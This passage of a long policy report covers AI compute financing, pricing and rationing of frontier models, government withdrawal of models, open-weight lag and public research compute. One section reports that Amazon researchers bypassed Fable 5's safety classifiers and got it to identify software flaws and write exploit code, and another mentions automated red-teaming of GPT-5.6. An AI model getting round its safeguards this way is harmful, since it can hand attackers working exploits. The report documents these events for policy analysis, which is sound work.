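| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

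The debt will probably never reach the full amount, because Anthropic starts repaying before the last racks arrive. The resale value is the main uncertainty, and Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate of it in any of the companies' filings.

Fluidstack would lose the income it uses to pay rent at the data centres, though it could look for another customer. If it failed to pay, Google's support would apply. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, which would let it use the building. Alternatively, it can make a termination payment that reduces the project's debt, leaving TeraWulf's company with an empty building to relet. If the debt still went unpaid, the lenders could claim the site. Google's support takes effect only when each lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings.

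After a default, Broadcom could have the racks while Google had the buildings around them. Each would need the other, or a new tenant, to use what it held. Google is the most natural user, since its own models and cloud customers already run on TPUs. If Anthropic failed, one of its main competitors could therefore gain more than a gigawatt of compute. The collateral is hardware and buildings, so taking it over wouldn't give anyone the Claude models. At their own data centres, Amazon and Microsoft would keep their machines, lose the promised revenue and look for other customers.

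Anthropic has enough cash that it is unlikely to default soon, and a credit squeeze would probably affect smaller companies first. Anthropic has warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build sites, and that they may deliver late, deliver less than promised or not deliver at all if they can't get it. A developer could therefore lose much of its planned compute even if it pays all its own bills on time.

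### Who would gain from a bust

Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Others hope that a crash would leave behind cheap capacity that newcomers could use. Earlier busts both let dominant companies absorb rivals and left cheap capacity for newcomers.

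American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Railway spending reached nearly 5% of the country's output in the early 1870s (Fortune, 2026). The railway companies had borrowed heavily, and when they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and caused one of New York's biggest banks to fail (EconoFact). By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2003 also ended in consolidation. Level 3 bought the networks of several bankrupt competitors, and Verizon absorbed MCI, formerly WorldCom.

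The tracks and cables stayed useful under their new owners, and access to them remained broad even as control became more concentrated. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, points out that farmers continued to profit from reaching distant markets, and that companies built online shops and streaming services on fibre laid in the 1990s. The owners couldn't capture most of these gains. Railway companies charged by weight and distance, eventually under regulated rates, and knew little about which farms were most profitable.

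Kshirsagar doubts that AI would follow this pattern, for two reasons. Cloud companies can see which of their customers' products are succeeding and launch competing ones, whereas railways could not easily compete with farms. He also puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, compared with decades for track or fibre. A newcomer that bought two-year-old chips from a bankrupt data centre would be competing against the richest companies, the only ones that can afford to keep buying the latest chips.

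His estimate of chip life looks too short for many uses. Lenders accepted five-year leases on Anthropic's racks, and in 2026 Anthropic paid what may have been a premium for Colossus 1. But both deals took place during a shortage, and chip prices would be much lower in a bust. The economist Brad DeLong expects clusters of AI chips to remain valuable for analysing large datasets even if language models become a cheap commodity.

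Old chips also take up expensive space, so newcomers would need cheap sites as well as cheap chips. If new chips do four times as much work per watt, a newcomer would need 4 GW of old chips to match 1 GW of new ones. At $10.6 billion per gigawatt, the buildings alone would cost about $42 billion, compared with $35 billion to $45 billion for a new gigawatt including its chips. Even free chips would then save almost nothing, and the electricity bill would be four times as high. If a crash also halved the price of buildings, space for the old chips would cost $21 billion, while the new gigawatt would still cost $29 billion to $40 billion.

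Existing contracts make it unlikely that newcomers could take over capacity at the largest sites after a crash. Google, Broadcom and Nvidia can take over some of the leases they have backed, so they would have the first chance to use the capacity or choose its next tenant. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that the biggest technology companies can absorb short-term losses that others can't. A very deep crash could still weaken the companies that backed leases, since they would have to pay on their guarantees while their own sales fell.

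Wheeler's prediction is therefore the more likely one for sites with a large sponsor. Newcomers would have better chances with neoclouds that had borrowed without a sponsor, because the lenders would want any tenant who could pay. A government could also buy data centres. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy proposal published by Vanderbilt University, suggests that Congress turn stranded ones into a public cloud.

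Second-hand compute would be much more useful for running models than for training frontier ones. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could be the asset that outlasts a crash, since trained parameters don't wear out. A start-up could rent a failed neocloud's chips and offer such a model cheaply, but it would still depend on someone else to train the next one.

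## Who gets to use frontier models

The projects that concentrate control over compute have also let AI companies serve far more people. After OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled annually for two years, ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead quoted by Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies. CTV News reported that OpenAI also counts more than two million businesses among its users.

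Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In February, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million paying consumers, or roughly one for every 18 users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Free users often can't use the best model, and even paying customers may have to wait for it.

### What frontier AI costs to use

Developers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The table shows prices for four models in June and July 2026. Prices for the three GPT-5.6 models come from OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, and those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 come from the technology site Noqta. The last column shows the cost of a job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 100,000.

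| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $4.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30 | $8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50 | $15.00 |

According to OpenAI, Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which it released two months earlier, at half the price. That decline is much faster than even the tenfold yearly fall some researchers estimate for a fixed level of performance. But the figure comes from one company's comparison of its own products, so it is weak evidence of the long-run rate.

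The price of a given level of ability can fall while the best model stays expensive. Fable 5 costs almost twice as much as Sol for the job in the table, and over nine times as much as Luna. A customer's bill can also rise even as the price per token drops, because customers tend to give better models longer jobs. GPT-5.6's "ultra" mode can also use many more tokens than a single copy of the model would, because it splits a task among several copies.

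### Rationing when capacity runs short

Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while global capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold, according to estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The two are hard to compare directly, but if they started level and both trends lasted a year, customers would want roughly three times as many tokens at the old prices as providers could supply.

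The shortage is easiest to see in the rental market for chips. Epoch's estimate of a 30% rise in 2026 covers chip-hour prices in general. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of one-year H100 contracts, which rose 38% from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips available without a contract had sold out, and customers who already had them wouldn't give them up.

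The price of using a given level of AI can fall even when chip rents rise. If a chip costs 38% more per hour to rent but better software lets it produce twice as many tokens in that time, the cost per token falls by 31%.

AI companies can also ration access without changing the listed price. Anthropic was limiting use of its models before its May 2026 deal with SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The deal gave it more than 300 MW of new capacity within a month. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paid plans. It also stopped lowering limits for Pro and Max subscribers at busy times and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models.

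This is good evidence that a large compute project can widen access, since customers could check their new limits the same day. The relief was brief, because Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, brought a new shortage. When it returned to the market on 1 July, after a government order had taken it offline, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, after which they would have to pay per use. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic wanted to see how much demand and compute it had before promising subscribers more.

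Anthropic extended the offer twice. On 20 July it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans, with use still capped at half of the allowance. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got a one-time credit of $100, enough for six of the Fable jobs in the table, and then had to pay API prices. The Decoder reported that regular limits fell by 33% on the same day. This returned subscribers to their earlier limits, because a temporary 50% increase had ended.

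Competition probably made Anthropic more generous than it had planned. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model once OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up enough chips. A developer short of compute has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model, and customers can influence that choice only by leaving.

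The same tiers were still in place in December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Free users get no Fable model, Pro subscribers pay by use, and Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models. OpenAI sells faster responses at a higher price, and it initially offered a very fast version of Sol, running on Cerebras chips, only to selected customers while it added capacity.

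These methods favour different people. A usage limit treats everyone on the same plan alike, but it hurts those with the longest jobs. Higher prices favour whoever has the most money or the most valuable task. Long contracts favour companies that can predict their needs years ahead, and Anthropic has offered large customers discounts for signing them. By April 2026, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, twice as many as two months before. A developer has obvious reasons to serve such customers first.

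### When developers hold a model back

Extra chips wouldn't have made every frontier model available in 2026. A shortage of compute, a developer's own decision and a government order each limited access to Anthropic's newest models within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Selected partners get Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Cyberattack risk |
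| 9 June | Everyone gets Fable 5, and selected partners get Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Cyberattack risk |
| 12 June | Both models go offline | US government | National security |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations get Mythos 5 back | US government | National security |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, with a cap for subscribers | Anthropic | Compute, for the cap |

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic shared it with a group of partners for defensive use instead of releasing it to the public, as The Information reported. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable's conversations and block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 has fewer such limits and is available only to trusted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

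Safeguards also have drawbacks for people who have access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder for attackers to get through. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers. Anyone who pays can use Fable 5, but a security researcher may find it less useful than a weaker model.

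Limited release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, but the developer chooses which defenders get access. A hospital or small software company without access still has the same flaws, and may learn of them only when one of the developer's partners publishes a fix. OpenAI made a similar objection to its own restricted launch in June, saying that such limits keep the best tools from users including cyber defenders.

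Safety testing needs much less compute than serving customers. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. Fewer than 1,000 of those chips could do that in a month. The delay from testing comes mostly from the weeks people need to find and fix weaknesses, so a bigger data centre wouldn't shorten it much.

Some models never reach customers. Epoch's database of AI models listed Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased in May 2026, and Epoch notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Keeping a strong model internal avoids the risk of misuse, saves the chips needed to serve it, and stops competitors from training on its answers. A company can therefore truthfully cite whichever reason makes it look best, and outsiders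 usually can't tell which one mattered most.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, under which giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

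The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argues that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

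Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger. Anthropic ran the tests itself, though, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after going offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of approved US organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

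While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days after the preview began.

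### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, was supposed to make this process more predictable. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, they could give the government access to it for 30 days before release. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

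The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that secret rules would let an administration favour companies it likes, or give only one political party early access to a model. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model.

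Supporters and critics of government review agree on more than the word "licensing" suggests. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and open procedures. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects mainly to how the government decided on the June order, arguing that it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

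In June, the government took one company's models off the market and decided when another company could launch, which supports calling this licensing in practice, at least for the most capable models. It is less clear that the government was punishing a refusal to cooperate. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable's safeguards before the launch and received the order anyway. Outsiders have not seen enough of the government's reasoning to say whether security or the administration's bad relations with the company mattered more.

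In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may see its text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued in September for information about the framework. Until the rules are public, a company planning a product around the next model can't know whether 30 days of review will delay it.

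Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Delays of 12 and 19 days are too short to do that on their own. Customers abroad may worry more about another government order than about the days they lost in June, and some will want a model no government can switch off.

### How far behind open-weight models are

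Open-weight models protect users from losing access, since their developers can't take them back. But these models are some months behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open model lagged the best model overall by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. It combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in the period, it finds the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than the best open model available that day. The lag is the time between the two dates.

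The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better", because the scores are uncertain. Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central score must be higher, the average lag grows to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On central scores alone, it was more than six months behind when the study ended on 28 May. But its plausible range is 148 to 159, so it might have been level with a much newer model.

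Most other estimates are longer than four months. The table includes newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a UK AI Security Institute finding reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| What the test covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
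| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber abilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap between public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models tune them to well-known tests. Private tests are a better guide to how a model will do on new work, so six months or more is probably closer to what a customer would notice. None of these figures includes unreleased closed models.

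The cyber results also imply a limit on what developers can achieve by withholding a model. If open models match it in six or seven months, and users can remove the open models' safeguards, defenders have about half a year to fix the flaws that the withheld model can find.

For many jobs, a model from half a year ago is good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) found that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid growth. Businesses that can credibly switch to such a model have more bargaining power, even if they stay with Claude.

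### What it takes to run an open model

The weights are free, but a large model needs a lot of memory just to load:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Servers usually come with eight chips, so running the model means renting two servers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The table uses SemiAnalysis' March price of $2.35 an hour for each chip.

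| Model | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of chips | Yearly rent for full servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | $330,000 (16 chips) |
| Kimi K3, one byte each | 2,800 GB | 35 | $820,000 (40 chips) |
| Kimi K3, half a byte each | 1,400 GB | 18 | $490,000 (24 chips) |

Storing each parameter in half a byte saves memory but can make the model slightly worse. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them would be enough to run the model. But the model needs additional memory to keep track of each conversation, and a busy service needs extra servers.

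Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This greatly reduces the computation, but the machine running the model still has to keep all 235 billion in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

Sharing chips makes the cost manageable. If Kimi K3's 40 chips could serve 10,000 regular users, the rent would be $82 a year per user. A firm with 20 employees that rented the same chips for itself would pay $41,000 a year per employee. Most small users will therefore buy access from a cloud company that runs the model for many customers, and chip shortages will affect them much as they affect Anthropic's customers. But these users can choose between companies, since anyone with enough chips can offer the same model.

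### Who gains and who loses

Consumers are the largest group to have gained access to AI. Over a billion people can use it, most of them for free, and as models get cheaper, companies will be able to afford to give away better ones. But consumers are also the first to lose access to the newest model when compute is short, as Pro subscribers did in July.

Large firms have the best access because they can reserve capacity, negotiate discounts and get on the short lists for restricted models. But they were also badly exposed to the June order, because many employ foreign nationals and have built AI into their internal systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies might have to stop automated tools from passing a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

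A start-up can now build on a model that performs about as well as the April flagship for half the price, and can threaten to switch to an open model if its supplier raises prices. Start-ups are worse off when access depends on being known to a developer or to the government. Twelve days without GPT-5.6 would matter little to most of them, but a security company could lose customers to a competitor that had Mythos for months.

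Users outside the United States face a risk of being cut off from frontier models that Americans mostly don't. In June, Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreign users, and there would be less pressure within the United States to lift it. A company in India or Germany can protect itself by keeping a copy of Kimi K3, if it can get the 18 to 35 chips needed to load it. But it would depend on Moonshot and China's export rules to get the next version.

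## Compute for universities and public research

University researchers can subscribe to ChatGPT or download an open-weight model on the same terms as anyone else. But finding out how a frontier model works, or whether its developer's claims are true, can take far more compute than most of them have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips Nvidia sells for AI) at a time. DeepSeek's V3 is famous for being cheap, but its final training run would have taken 80 years on four of the chips DeepSeek used.

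### What researchers can do with a few chips

Four H100s can hold a fairly large open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at one byte per parameter. Researchers can then look inside the model, alter it and measure how its behaviour changes. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, don't fit, but shared services can help. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding one at Northeastern University that will let researchers explore the internal computations of large language models on a public cluster, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

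Outside researchers can usually study a closed model only by sending it questions and examining the answers. This reveals many kinds of failure but not their causes. Researchers also can't test the models that developers keep for themselves, which are more capable than the public ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Researchers can answer some questions only by training a new model. If a developer claims that a change to its training data made a model safer, independent researchers would have to train the model twice to check the claim fully, once with the change and once without. Each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model, and the researchers would have to guess much of the training method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and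 released it as open source for four.

Companies produced 87 of those 95 models, or 92%. Another five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations, and one from academia alone. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as whether they advance the state of the art or are widely cited. The 92% is therefore a good guide to who builds prominent models, but not to who has good ideas. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes Olmo's results to careful selection and cleaning of its training data.

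### Does more compute lead to better research?

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) suggests that the need for compute pushed some universities out of AI research. The study examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It dated the rise of deep learning to 2012, when a University of Toronto team showed how well the method could recognise images, and used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened without that rise. Large companies and elite universities increased their presence at AI conferences, while universities ranked 201st to 500th in the world lost ground.

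In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in compute-heavy topics, especially foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. They expected academics to play a smaller part in advancing these models and to rely more on open models from companies.

Newer studies of individual papers find a weaker link between compute and success. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024, including 5,889 about foundation models. They used a language model to extract each paper's computing details and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs, but more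 strongly related to total computing power. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers used less compute on average than accepted papers, but the two groups were very similar.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's hardware by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the chip's peak speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the computing power but received only 27% to 32% of the citations.

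Among papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times the computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher for citations, after adjusting for conference and team size. Computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the effect was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

The older and newer findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ahmed and Wahed, and later Besiroglu and colleagues, looked at who takes part in AI research. The newer studies compare completed papers, so they leave out a project that needed 5,000 chips and never started. Researchers also choose questions they can study with the chips they have. About three-quarters of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected had an academic senior author, but only 13% were about pre-training,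 the expensive first stage of building a model. Universities can therefore write most of the papers about foundation models while companies build nearly all the prominent models.

Poor reporting probably also makes the link look weaker than it is. Only about 17% of those papers gave the number of GPUs used. In 140 cases, the team could compare the paper with the author's own account, and 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than their papers listed. Research that tests a company's model through an API may also depend on thousands of chips that the paper doesn't list.

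The link may be stronger in other sciences. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) analysed more than five million papers across 27 fields, identifying supercomputer use from the acknowledgements. Papers that combined AI with a supercomputer had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with 5% for papers that used neither. The comparison adjusts for the authors' affiliations and earlier citations, but stronger teams may still be better at getting supercomputer time, so the machines may explain only part of the difference.

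More compute would help some researchers much more than others. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they worried more about talent and data than about compute, except for those who already used a lot of compute and wanted more.

### How public programmes share out compute

The main US programme for academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads with other agencies and private donors. Its pilot began in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF reports more than 800 research projects, probably because its count leaves out some of the teaching.

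Researchers can apply to the NAIRR Pilot for compute if they work at an eligible organisation in the United States, usually regardless of citizenship. Universities, non-profits, public agencies and some small companies qualify. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes how applicants write up to three pages and show how they calculated the compute they need. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee matches successful projects with machines. Applicants hear back within three months. Successful applicants must use the compute within a year and make their results public. A smaller start-up award supports projects of up to three months, with a decision in two weeks.

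Sample applications give an idea of what a project might get. One, rated excellent in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), is for 50,000 GPU-hours, or just under six GPUs running for a year, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. Another is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens. These are teaching examples, so the average award may be quite different. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 56 times as many GPU-hours as the first application would provide.

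Five of the publicly funded systems in NAIRR have H100-class chips, about 1,360 in total, and NAIRR users share some of these systems with other research programmes. Companies also donate computing time. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million H100-hours (NSF), equal to running about 114 chips for a year. Donations can stop, and Dahan listed the Amazon, Google and Nvidia cloud services as "on pause" in January 2026.

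The donors have some influence over who uses their products because every resource provider has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the private partners. Researchers who want to use OpenAI's donated credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models can't hide theirs. This is a small example of a problem Marciniak raises, which is that public-interest researchers may depend on the companies they evaluate.

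NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays for running and coordinating the service, but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. When NSF opened the competition for the centre in 2025, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR (FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*).

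The Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, has more money to give out. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million through it, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer warn that short deadlines favour universities that already have partners and grant-writing staff. Such universities were already the main users of national computing resources. Between 2014 and 2023, before NAIRR, researchers at universities in the top US research category accounted for 71% of users and about three-quarters of the computing time.

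Two states have their own plans. New York's Empire AI began in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private commitments, and gives researchers at its member institutions a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for research, and to report by January 2027. The law left funding for CalCompute to later budgets.

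Britain's AI Research Resource started with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the larger, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each worth roughly one H100. OpenAI used an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

5,400 ÷ 1,740,000 ≈ 0.3%

The British government plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would provide about 6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's total is still growing fast.

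Public programmes could get more from the chips they have. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) found that two other British research facilities, IRIS and DiRAC, take months to allocate computing time, and that reviews can take 60 to 100 staff hours. Facilities usually charge projects for the hours they reserve, even if the machines are mostly idle, so researchers have a reason to ask for too much.

In the United States, universities pool more than 1,400 GPUs through the National Research Platform. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average GPU use rose from 21% to 31% after the platform introduced reservations for one popular chip. At the earlier rate of use, getting the same increase would have required almost 50% more GPUs. However, many of the GPUs are old, and spare time on them is little use to someone who needs 500 new ones at once.

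### Proposals for public AI

The idea of public AI is older than ChatGPT. A blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center (2020) called for national or European institutions to provide large models and compute, so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on Google and Facebook. The same year, Stanford experts were urging the US government to create a National Research Cloud (Axios' *Inequality grows in AI research* (2020)).

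The most ambitious proposal is for a public body to train a frontier model. That body could choose the model's purpose and publish the data and code as well as the weights. Isambard-AI has enough chips to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three weeks. If the experiments before that run took the same share of total compute as they do at other developers, the whole project would occupy the machine for three to seven months. Swiss public institutions have trained an open model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer.

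The frontier is much harder to reach. At $2.35 per chip-hour, a $500 million training run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about four and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A government could buy more chips, but it would have to keep spending at the pace of the leading companies. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities can't compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and checking where knowledge comes from. Their case against competing is convincing, but checking claims about AI also takes compute and often requires access that developers don't give.

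Pooled national facilities are a more modest option, and the European Union and India have such programmes. Sharing machines and technical staff makes sense because few universities need thousands of chips all year. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic groups may lack the hardware engineers that large training runs require.

Chips age quickly, but this is a stronger objection to a public frontier model than to a shared research facility, because chips that are several years old are still good enough for many academic projects. NAIRR still offers Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. Chen and colleagues found that the A100, from 2020, was still the most common chip in language-processing research in 2025.

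Instead of building public supercomputers, governments could give researchers grants to rent compute. This avoids the wait for a new building and lets each project choose suitable chips, but the money goes to cloud companies and leaves no public machine behind. Buying machines also means relying on large suppliers. Isambard-AI and all five of NAIRR's H100-class systems run on Nvidia chips, so much of the public money spent on independent research goes to the company that supplies most of the industry. NAIRR also offers some machines from smaller chip makers such as Cerebras and SambaNova, but its orders are too small to change the market much.

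Grants could also widen the gaps between universities. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute without addressing shortages of talent and data might worsen inequality, since well-staffed groups can use the extra compute soonest. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality* suggests that the field create benchmark tracks for research that uses little compute, which would be cheaper than grants.

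The last proposal is to require developers to give approved researchers access to their models. Access is currently voluntary, and its results are hard to judge. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reviewed ten programmes that offer academics AI tools or compute, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten didn't say how long access lasts, and seven published no measure of whether anyone used it. Lavinda had been awarded a 25-seat workspace and asked her university whether her team could use it. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automated ticket. We can't tell from one case how common such delays are, but it illustrates why the number of awards is a poor measure of access.

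A legal right of access could go further than free seats and credits. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to share some data with approved researchers, and a similar rule for AI could cover training records, earlier versions of a model, or supervised access to its weights. Developers would have reasonable concerns about leaks and trade secrets, and someone would have to decide which researchers qualify. But this is the only one of these proposals that would let outsiders examine the frontier models that companies use, including those they haven't released. Researchers would still need compute for the larger tests, and a law could require developers to provide that too.

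## Countries that host the data centres and countries that do not

A government can inspect, tax and regulate a data centre on its own territory far more easily than one abroad, but most countries host few. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

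### Where the compute is

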